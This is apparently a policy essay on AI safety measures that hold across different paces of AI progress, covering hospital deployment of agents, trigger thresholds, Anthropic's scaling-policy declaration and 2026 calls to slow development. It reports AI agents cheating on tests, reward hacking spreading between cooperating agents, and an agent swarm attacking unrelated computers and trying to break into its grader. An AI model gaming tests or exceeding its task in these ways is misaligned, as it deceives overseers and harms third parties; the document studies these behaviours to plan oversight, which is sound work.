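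If an organisation's agents did 1,000 tasks a day and cheated at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, it would have eight cases a day to find. The real number may be lower, because test scenarios probably encourage cheating more than most office work does. The wide range between models suggests that developers can reduce cheating, and a plateau in capability might give them time to do so. But a plateau wouldn't end the problem, because many organisations would keep using older or cheaper models.

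### What the two camps agreed on

The best-known attempt to find measures that suit any trajectory came from people with opposite forecasts. In July 2025 Thomas Larsen, who had worked on *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor attended a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. With Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

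Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft based on conversations with them. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor revised it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. It appeared that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Five of its eleven points are about how AI will develop. The two teams agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI existed, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be a normal technology. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on nearly all existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. Their shared forecast about scientific discovery, as most people would read it, has already failed in mathematics.

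The other six points are about what to do:

- Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people intend. People should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and develop controls that work even if it is.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test AI systems during and after training. Whistleblowers and outside researchers need legal protection.
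- Governments should employ people who can follow what AI is able to do and where it is spreading.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it.
- Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

The agreement ends when AI becomes much more capable than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is useful but other controls can also help manage AI. The *AI 2027* team accepts this for weaker systems but expects those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it considers solving alignment essential. It also thinks people might one day hand important decisions to AI that has been rigorously shown to be safe, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain responsible for controlling AI. The essay doesn't take a position on licences, pauses or limits on open models, which are the measures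 people argue about most.

Agreement between opponents is fairly good evidence that a measure is robust, because each side would normally reject a measure that made sense only on the other's forecast. But this group was small and included no prominent hype critic, and the points they agreed on are general. "Independent audits" could mean a week of tests or a year of inspections at ten times the price, so someone still has to check whether a particular version of each measure is worth its cost.

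### How to sort the measures

A safety measure is robust if it is worth taking whether AI progress plateaus, slows, holds steady, or accelerates. A plateau is usually the hardest test because the danger is smallest then, but acceleration is a harder test for measures that take years to start working.

Requiring a safety measure to be worth taking on any trajectory is stricter than judging it by expected loss. Home insurance would fail such a test, since the owner loses money if the house never burns down, but buying it can still be sensible. A measure that is worthwhile on only one trajectory may likewise be worth taking if that trajectory is likely enough or bad enough.

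| Measure | If progress stalls | If progress accelerates | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing of AI | Shows buyers which products are safe | Reveals dangerous abilities sooner | Robust |
| Incident reporting | Shows which failures are common | Gives early signs of new ones | Robust |
| Basic computer security | Stops attacks that are already happening | Helps, but may not be enough | Robust |
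| DNA synthesis screening | Guards against ordinary misuse too | Blocks a step that AI can't do alone | Robust |
| Limits on open models | Little benefit, since capable ones are already public | May delay misuse by months | Depends on fast progress |
| Licences for developers | Protect large companies from competition | May stop a reckless developer | Depends on fast progress |
| A pause in development | Achieves almost nothing | Buys time for safety work | Depends on fast progress |

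Testing AI models is worthwhile on any trajectory because buyers need it now. They can't tell from an advertisement that one Gemini 4 model cheats more than twice as often as another. Sarma and colleagues want permanent testing organisations outside the AI companies. These organisations would keep their questions secret and replace them regularly, because developers can train a model on any test that stays fixed. If progress accelerates, the same staff could examine much more dangerous systems. A government that waited until then to hire them would have to train them during the acceleration.

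Official incident reporting is cheap and would improve on the public complaints available now. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects users' public complaints about AI agents. It lists 3,607 incidents, of which an AI classifier rated 618 as significant and 121 as severe, meaning that the harm was critical or impossible to undo. Nobody has verified the reports, people are more likely to post about dramatic failures, and nobody knows how many tasks went well, so the collection shows what kinds of things go wrong but not how often. If official reports included how much the agents were used, regulators could calculate incident rates and see whether they were rising. Companies may hide incidents if a report brings bad publicity or a fine, so the rules need to make reporting an incident less risky for them than hiding it.

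Basic security measures, such as installing updates, removing unused accounts and keeping backups, are worth taking on any trajectory because they protect against today's criminals. Protecting an AI model from a foreign intelligence service is far more expensive, and hard to justify if a free model of similar ability will appear within months. That level of security makes sense mainly for developers who expect their next models to be much more powerful.

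DNA synthesis screening is a good example of resilience. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders check the requested sequence against known dangerous ones and confirm who the customer is. AI might explain how to make a virus, but someone still has to get the physical material. Screening blocks that step however the attacker obtained the instructions, so it is useful even without AI. But in 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences for toxic proteins so that screening software often missed them. Software updates then fixed most of the problem. Screening also needs to be nearly universal, because an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

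The disputed measures are not worth taking if AI progress plateaus. Limiting open models would not remove the ones that criminals already have. Licences would harm competition whether or not anything dangerous was coming. A pause would do little harm if progress had already stalled, but it would also achieve nothing. If progress would otherwise be fast, a pause would have large benefits but also large harms, such as delayed medical research. Rivals would also need to join in, or they may take the lead.

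Other measures work only if AI progress is slow. One is letting courts settle who is liable for AI's mistakes, case by case over ten years. Another, according to Sarma and colleagues, is waiting to see how jobs change.

### Restricting access or building resilience

Restriction and resilience both aim to reduce the damage from misuse. Restriction keeps a dangerous ability away from attackers, usually for a limited time, while resilience makes the ability less useful to attackers who have it.

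Suppose a new model would let criminals do 10 units of damage a month for three years, or 360 in total. A restriction that delays their access by six months would prevent 60 units. Better defences that take a year to install and then halve the monthly damage would prevent 120. Doing both would prevent 180. So for damage that society can absorb and repair, resilience is often the better choice, and a delay helps most when defenders use it to prepare.

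A delay may be worth a great deal if a more dangerous model arrives every six months, because defences that take a year to install will always be behind. The same is true if one successful attack could kill millions of people. This argument applies to particular abilities, such as making biological weapons, and not to open models in general.

Resilience also depends on how quickly ordinary organisations act. AI helps defenders find flaws, and programmers fixed more than a thousand in the core of Linux in one month this autumn, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. But a fix protects only those who install it. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes the NCSC's advice to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* suggests defenders could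 use AI to strengthen their systems and detect threats. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, still expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### What different organisations should do

The same sorting gives different plans to different organisations, because each controls only some of the measures.

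| Organisation | Robust | Worth it mainly if progress is fast | Worth it mainly if progress is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Testing models before internal use as well as release, and monitoring their own agents | Security against foreign intelligence services, slowing development | Having people review everything AI writes |
| Governments | Technical staff, incident reporting, DNA screening, help for hospitals and utilities | Licences, pauses, limits on open models | Leaving new rules to the courts |
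| Organisations that only use AI | Limited permissions, quick updates, a way to work without AI | Preparing to work for weeks without networks | Long contracts for a single model |
| Funders of safety research | Independent testing, methods for monitoring and controlling AI | Emergency research on superhuman AI | Programmes for school students |

AI developers should also record how much of their own research AI does. Sarma and colleagues call this the most relevant early indicator of very rapid progress, and only the developers can measure it well. No company wants to be the only one publishing these numbers, since they could invite regulation or help competitors. A common format, agreed through an industry body or required by a government, would reduce that problem. The records would be useful even if progress plateaued, because they would be some of the best evidence of the plateau.

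For governments, technical expertise comes first because nearly every other measure relies on it. Sarma and colleagues also want the American government to support AI research and infrastructure continuously, whatever the timeline. That may be good economic policy, but it isn't a robust safety measure, because on the fastest trajectory it could make the danger arrive sooner.

Organisations that only use AI can't affect the trajectory, so their plans can concentrate on coping with it. Their task is the simplest in principle, but many are behind. Gartner surveyed 298 managers of computer infrastructure in the United States and Britain in June and July. Davison (2026) reports in *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions* that 95 per cent said their organisation had had at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year, yet 70 per cent believed their agents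 were operating within safe limits. An incident may be trivial, and Gartner sells advice on preventing them, but the two answers together suggest some overconfidence.

Funders can support work that companies won't pay for and governments are slow to start. Methods for controlling an AI system that might be misaligned are a good choice, because they could catch today's agents when they cheat and might also contain stronger ones. Research that applies only to superhuman AI may also be a good choice, particularly if few others are funding it, but funders should recognise that its value depends on fast progress.

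### A hospital that adopts AI agents

A hospital might want AI agents to summarise patients' records, write letters, book appointments and order supplies. Until now, 20 clerks have done most of this work. The hospital would have to decide what the agents may do, how to monitor them, who takes over when they fail and what happens if the supplier disappears.

#### Permissions

Gartner (2026) recommends setting controls according to how independently an agent acts. Its four levels would apply to the hospital like this:

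1. Observe: the agent can only read, for example to summarise a patient's history for a doctor.
2. Advise: it drafts a discharge letter, which the doctor checks and sends.
3. Act with approval: it books an appointment or orders supplies after a person has approved that action.
4. Act autonomously: it does these things by itself within fixed limits, and staff review the records and any exceptions.

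Gartner predicts that by 2027, 40 per cent of enterprises will give their autonomous agents less independence or shut them down, after incidents expose gaps in their controls. The hospital can avoid some of this by starting each task at a low level of independence. But Gartner warns against strict rules for simple agents, because such rules slow work down and encourage staff to build their own tools secretly.

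The hospital needs to enforce the limits in its software, because instructions alone don't work well enough. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Telling them firmly not to cheat reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more. An agent that books appointments should therefore have no access to prescriptions, whatever its instructions say. The accountants' institute ICAEW advises organisations to restrict agents' access to the open internet. For the hospital, that would reduce cheating and the chance that an outsider uses a web page to take control of an agent.

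#### Monitoring

Human approval of agents' actions works only if people have time to think. If a hospital's agents propose 600 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, one clerk needs five hours. At 6,000 actions a day, checking would take 50 hours, or about seven clerks. Rather than hire them, the hospital would probably let staff approve actions without looking, as happened with code reviews at the software firm that He and colleagues studied. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the cybersecurity agencies of five countries are also concerned that agents can act faster than people can review.

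For low-risk work, the hospital can check a random sample. Suppose agents do 1,000 tasks a day and cheat on 0.8 per cent of them, and a clerk checks 50. The chance that the sample includes at least one case of cheating is 1 − 0.992^50, or about 33 per cent, rising to about 87 per cent over five days. Sampling will reveal a pattern of cheating within a week or two, provided that the clerk recognises it. But it won't stop most individual errors, so any action that could hurt a patient needs to be checked beforehand.

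The hospital also needs automatic "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it does something unusual, such as cancelling 50 appointments in a minute. Only 15 per cent of the managers in Gartner's survey had them.

Agents that work together need more care than agents that work alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, although they rarely did so when working alone. Most also copied a cheat labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. If hospital agents behave in the same way, staff should reject a bad example and also remove it from the agents' shared records.

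#### Human fallback

A hospital that uses AI agents needs a way to keep working when they fail. This fallback is worth paying for on any trajectory, because attacks that involve no AI can also disrupt hospitals. One such attack was WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded payment. It spread through English hospitals in May 2017, using a Windows flaw that Microsoft had issued a fix for two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office reported an estimate of more than 19,000 cancelled appointments.

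If about 30 per cent of the clerks' work is urgent, the hospital could keep six of the 20 and have them run the booking system by hand one day a month. This would give up 30 per cent of the wage savings, but dismissing all 20 might cost more. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2029 employers will have rehired 30 per cent of the staff they replaced with AI, often at higher cost. This is a forecast, but experienced clerks are harder to find in an emergency than to keep.

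Gartner's Nathan Hill points out in Davison's article that an agent also gets harder to switch off as an organisation comes to depend on it. The hospital should decide in advance which agents it can stop at once and which it must keep running until a person takes over.

#### Supplier failure

An AI supplier could close, raise its prices or withdraw a model, especially after a crash. The hospital should keep its own copies of its data, instructions and test cases in a form that another supplier's model can use. It should also try a second model before it needs one. Two Gemini 4 models had cheating rates of 8.0 and 18.6 per cent, so even a replacement from the same developer may behave quite differently. After every change of model, including an automatic upgrade, the hospital should therefore return its agents to a lower level of independence until they have passed its tests.

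#### The same plan on three trajectories

| | Plateau | Steady progress | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Agents mostly advise or wait for approval | Agents do more tasks autonomously after tests | Autonomy only for actions that staff can undo |
| Monitoring | People check samples | Software does more of the checking, and people check the software | People can't keep up, so automatic cut-offs matter most |
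| Human fallback | Six clerks, with monthly practice | More practice, because skills fade | Preparation to run wards for days without networks |
| Supplier failure | Closures and price rises are the main risk | The hospital tests a second model every year | Models change every few months, and governments may restrict some |

The hospital can start with the plateau column and lose little if the plateau doesn't happen, because the other columns mostly extend the same measures. The exception is preparing to run for days without networks, which requires paper records, spare equipment and a lot of practice. That is hard to justify for AI alone unless attacks become much worse, but the hospital may want it anyway because of floods and power cuts.

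### Are robust measures enough?

Robust measures would probably be enough if AI progress plateaus. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these measures may be enough for much longer, because AI would spread slowly and society could keep improving its defences. If progress accelerates, the measures could be too weak or arrive too late.

If a hospital has three layers of security that each independently stop 90 per cent of attacks, one attack in 1,000 gets through. If cheap agents then raise the number of attacks from 1,000 a year to 100,000, the number that succeed rises from one to 100, even though the attacks are no more sophisticated. To get back to one a year, each layer would have to stop about 97.8 per cent. That may be achievable, since many organisations still neglect basic precautions. But if more capable agents also reduced each layer to stopping half of attacks, 12,500 a year would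 succeed.

The NCSC's statement that good practice prevents nearly all current attacks applies to 2026 and may not hold for long. NCSC's *Cyber chief* predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and calls for urgent investment in resilience. For biological weapons, even one successful attack might be too many. And if *AI 2027* is right that controls will fail against superhuman AI, auditing, reporting and patching will not make such a system safe.

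Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready on the shortest credible timelines. They note that some leaders of AI companies forecast human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. If it arrived in late 2027, planners would have about a year. A government could hire some experts, require incident reports and pay for DNA screening in that time, but it probably couldn't train a new generation of inspectors, replace every hospital's outdated computers or negotiate a treaty. They conclude that planners should begin at once and put the quickest measures first. This is sensible for anyone who expects very fast progress, but on longer timelines the slow measures need the earliest start, so a government with enough staff should begin both.

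These are good reasons to consider trajectory-dependent measures as well, but not to skip the robust ones. A licensing authority needs people who can test the models it licenses, and countries that agree to a pause need a way to detect secret development. A government that expects to need drastic measures therefore has even more reason to build technical expertise now.

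## How can safety plans change as evidence comes in?

A government that has hired experts and secured its computers still has to decide when, if ever, to bring in licences, a pause or defences against much stronger AI. It can wait until something happens and then argue about what to do, or it can settle part of the argument with a trigger, which is an observation named in advance that obliges an organisation to review or change its plan.

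### What a trigger needs

A usable trigger has five parts:

1. An indicator, which is something the planner can measure repeatedly.
2. A threshold, the value at which the planner must act.
3. A prepared response, with a budget and any legal powers it needs.
4. The time the response needs, counted from the day the indicator crosses the threshold. This includes the delay before anyone publishes the measurement and the time spent deciding.
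5. A named person or body that decides whether the indicator has crossed the threshold.

Planners easily neglect the fourth part. If the indicator doubles every d months and the response takes L months, the threshold has to be no higher than:

T = D / 2^(L/d)

Here D is the level at which the response must be ready. Suppose a regulator wants a new safeguard in place before AI can do, with a 50% success rate, tasks that take a person 160 hours, or about a working month. The 160-hour figure is arbitrary, but the arithmetic is the same for any level.

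| Time the response needs | Threshold if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Threshold if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 months | 49 hours | 16 hours |
| 24 months | 15 hours | 1.6 hours |

The best models now have a horizon of about 40 hours. At the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, they would reach 160 hours in about seven months, so a safeguard that takes a year to build would be late even if work started now. The regulator should have started work on a safeguard that takes two years to build in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and a half.

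The pace can also change after the regulator sets the threshold. If the regulator chose 49 hours because it expected the horizon to double every seven months, but the horizon then doubled every 3.6 months, the regulator would have six months' warning instead of twelve. It should therefore recalculate the threshold whenever it updates the indicator.

A low threshold produces more false alarms, which create pressure to relax it, as *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* warns. A regulator could wait for two quarterly measurements in a row before acting, but the horizon would grow by nearly 80 per cent in the three months between them. It is usually better to start the slow, cheap parts of the response, such as drafting a law and training inspectors, at a low threshold and bring the law into force at a higher one.

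The measurements also need steady funding. Without it, a continuously updated indicator becomes an occasional check that gives no early warning. Sarma and colleagues think that even annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s. They recommend tracking several imperfect indicators, since any one of them can be misleading.

### A method from flood planning

Flood planners have a more complete method for changing plans over time. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set it out in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), using the Rhine delta in the Netherlands as their example. It works roughly like this:

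1. For each measure, find the conditions in which it will stop being good enough.
2. List the measures that could take over, and how long each takes to build.
3. Draw the possible routes from one measure to the next, like lines on a railway map, and mark early choices that would close off later ones.
4. Pick a route, take the steps that can't wait, and name the signals for changing to another route.

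The first step is to tie the plan to a condition instead of a date. A dyke that can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise will last 100 years if the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years if it rises 10. Engineers can agree on the 50-centimetre limit even if they disagree about how fast the sea will rise.

The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, plans London's Thames defences in a similar way. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also intends to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier, so that the work can be finished by 2070.

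A hospital's defences against AI-driven cyberattacks could follow the same pattern. The lead times here are invented:

| Measure | Stops being enough when | What takes over | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good basic practice | Attackers regularly break into organisations that follow it | Automatic detection and repair | 1 year |
| Automatic detection and repair | Attackers exploit new flaws faster than the hospital can install fixes | Separate networks for vital equipment | 3 years |

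The hospital may therefore need to start separating its networks before automatic defences have failed, or even before it has finished installing them.

Adaptive pathways suit AI less well than floods. The sea rises slowly, anyone can measure it, and nobody gains by hiding the readings. AI can improve a great deal in one budget year, tests of its abilities become outdated, and a few companies hold the best data. AI companies also face competitive pressure that flood planners don't, since a company that slows down may simply lose its lead. The method is therefore most useful for organisations adjusting to AI, such as hospitals and utilities, and much less useful against a catastrophe that could happen before anyone had seen a smaller version of it.

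Still, marking choices that rule out later ones is useful everywhere. Releasing an open model is one such choice, because nobody can withdraw it.

### Which evidence each policy should follow

The right indicator depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should follow capability, economic policy should follow observed effects, and support for innovation should not be delayed for either.

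For security, they would consider whether a new ability changes the balance between attackers and defenders or defeats an existing safeguard, not just whether a test score has gone up. This is sensible, because a model can get much better at mathematics without making a hospital less safe.

Waiting for observed effects before acting is safe only when the action is switching on an economic programme that already exists. Governments have to set up unemployment insurance and retraining well before mass job losses begin.

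Sarma and colleagues give two example triggers that should make planners doubt longer timelines. One is AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. At the recent pace, METR's 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time, would reach two working weeks in early 2027. A regulator would have to decide whether that success rate is high enough to meet the trigger.

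Their other example is AI automating more than half of AI research. This could mean half the code, half the working hours or half the decisions about what to study. A company might automate half the code years before it automates half the decisions. Anyone who adopts this trigger should write down which measure they mean, and how they will count it, before the figure gets close to 50 per cent.

### Thresholds in developers' safety policies

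AI developers already use triggers in their safety frameworks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks are voluntary. A company typically names a dangerous ability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it or comes close.

The three best-known frameworks all include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates from July 2026. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

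| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI research | Models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost, or AI has doubled the pace of progress | "High": every researcher gains the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineer. "Critical": AI research is fully automated | AI substantially speeds up progress, or can fully automate the work of an AI research team |
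| Response | More security research, monitoring, testing and outside review | Stronger security at High. At Critical, a halt until safeguards exist | Stronger security and a reviewed argument that deployment is safe |
| If rivals do less | Delays development only in certain competitive situations | May lower its requirements, after saying so publicly | Treats its security levels as recommendations for the whole field |

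All three companies make some allowance for rivals, and Anthropic's has changed the most. Its earlier policy committed it to pausing development if required safeguards weren't ready, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of its own plans and a list of more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unless others do too.

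Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument about its rivals, so a promise that depends on what rivals do may never constrain anyone.

The policy's change log shows how often a trigger can change as models get close to it. In October 2024, Anthropic decided that a model's ability to survive and copy itself without help would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its next security standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to stop. In July 2026, it decided that its AI research threshold would not be met if progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would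 have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic gave reasons for each change, some of them good. It also strengthened parts of the policy by adding regular risk reports and giving the trust that oversees the company new powers to demand outside reviews. But if a company can rewrite its own threshold, its policy is only a plan, and outsiders shouldn't count on it as they would on a law.

In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe under its safety framework. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its list of risks five months later.

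### How Anthropic declared its threshold met

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. To meet the threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would have without much help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it had sustained over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even more acceleration.

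"Twice the rate" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the rate, the gain would be 81-fold.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how Anthropic's position changed:

| Date in 2026 | Where | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk report | Progress had accelerated by less than a factor of 2 |
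| 26 October | Share offering documents | It might not identify a large acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened once, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 | That model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | It had met the threshold |

The last two entries are compatible. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

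METR had already read the full August risk report and criticised the public version, which it thought understated the acceleration. The full version's figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than 2, so Anthropic's statement was accurate, but most readers would have imagined something lower. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

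In Anthropic's example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76-fold a year instead of 81-fold. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart, as the wide range around METR's later estimate shows. A planner who waits for clear proof that the factor exceeds 2 will therefore probably act long after it first did.

Anthropic was right to let expectations count toward its trigger, because benchmarks show how fast research was going when developers built the models, so a trigger that uses only observed results will always be late. But outsiders can't check an expectation. METR says Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other things, and Anthropic hasn't specified which models it means or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic could give its forecasts to an outside evaluator now and publish them a year later, when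 they would be less useful to competitors and anyone could see how accurate they were.

What the declaration obliges Anthropic to do is fairly modest. Under its policy, the company plans to:

- pay for ambitious research into protecting its models from the best-equipped attackers;
- keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by people or by AI systems;
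- test its models' behaviour systematically, including by examining their inner workings;
- get better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them;
- publish its progress, with a review by at least one independent expert.

Under the policy, Anthropic promises to delay development in only two situations, and neither seems to apply. The first is that Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, but OpenAI's best model is close to Anthropic's. The second is that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse, but nobody has shown that every rival is well protected. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision to its managers.

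By mid-November Anthropic was still evaluating what the declaration implied. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the first amendment that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible. Anthropic was also considering a change to its policy to preserve human control. If made, that change would matter more than anything the threshold requires.

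### Should triggers be binding?

Sarma and colleagues warn that AI has passed many milestones without much effect on policy, and that automatic tripwires are hard to specify. Anthropic's experience supports the warning about tripwires. It has written and revised its threshold for AI research several times since 2024, and in July it admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". An automatic rule based on an early version might have been triggered for the wrong reason or never triggered.

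But the first warning could also be an argument for binding commitments. When AI passed a bar exam or won a mathematics medal, little changed, partly because nobody had promised to act if it did. People get used to each new ability and move on to the next, and a promise made beforehand is one of the few protections against this.

Companies resist such promises for understandable reasons. *The coordination gap* explains that a written trigger exposes a company's trade-offs and limits its managers' freedom, which they may want when competition gets tougher. The company that slows down bears the whole loss, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this worse. In experiments where players had to contribute to a common fund to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapsed when they didn't know how much was needed, even though they all wanted to avoid the disaster.

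The paper proposes a public registry to which AI developers, cloud companies, utilities and government agencies would submit "if-then" plans for a set of scenarios. Each organization would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority in charge could then find gaps and contradictions in the plans before a crisis. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their trigger was met.

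The registry is a good idea even without the bond, since utilities can't plan for a developer's emergency shutdown if they don't know about it. The bond would have to be enormous to work. Anthropic took in $17 billion in one quarter, so the threat of losing $100 million would hardly affect a decision about its main product.

A reasonable compromise is to make the procedure binding and leave the final response open. If an indicator crosses its threshold, a body outside the company would have, say, 30 days to examine the evidence and publish a decision. Meanwhile, the company could not begin a larger training run or give the model more independence. A false alarm would hold the company up for a month, which is tolerable, and the company would no longer benefit from delay. Large, lasting measures such as licences should still need a deliberate decision, because one faulty measurement could otherwise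 set the rules for years.

A fixed deadline also puts the burden of proof on the company, which has to show why it should carry on. Without a deadline, people who are worried must prove that the threshold has been crossed.

### The September calls to slow down

Two months before Anthropic's declaration, the heads of the leading AI companies called for slower progress. Before that, in July, 1,171 people who work at such companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, wanted the option to slow down but did not say that anyone should use it yet.

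On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to their task, sacrificed individual agents for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them.

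Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable and equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Planners can check this personal forecast by September 2027.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
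2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. They would need governments' help, because some kinds of cooperation between competitors raise legal problems.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify them.

Amodei doesn't want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn a great deal from today's models about controlling strong ones. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. This is a good answer to people who ask what a delay would be for, though it assumes that companies would spend the time on safety.

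The other companies followed, and within nine hours the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in social media posts.

Critics asked who would be in charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leader has less to lose than its rivals from a rule that holds everyone in place, which is a reason to give the decision to somebody else, even if the proposal is sound.

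The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that it was unclear how far the companies would limit themselves, and White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* found policymakers divided over how to balance safety and innovation. Companies that want to limit the pace also need an agreed way to measure it, which is hard to establish, as Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold shows.

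The first result was a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was also considering whether to make the commitments legally binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

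Amodei's first step has gone furthest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, he reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and that the accord encourages similar access at other companies. On the second step, there is still no agreed limit on the pace of progress. On the third, the White House and China have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

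Anthropic's share offering suggests why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the documents as showing that the company will accept evaluators but won't slow down alone. In his reading, its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. Such a company can sincerely want a limit on how fast everyone develops AI and still develop it as fast as it can until that limit exists.

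In November Amodei moved from voluntary steps to law, proposing an American statute with risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and measures to pace the leading companies. States could go further in most areas, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the state and liability provisions but thinks that even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are far from adequate.

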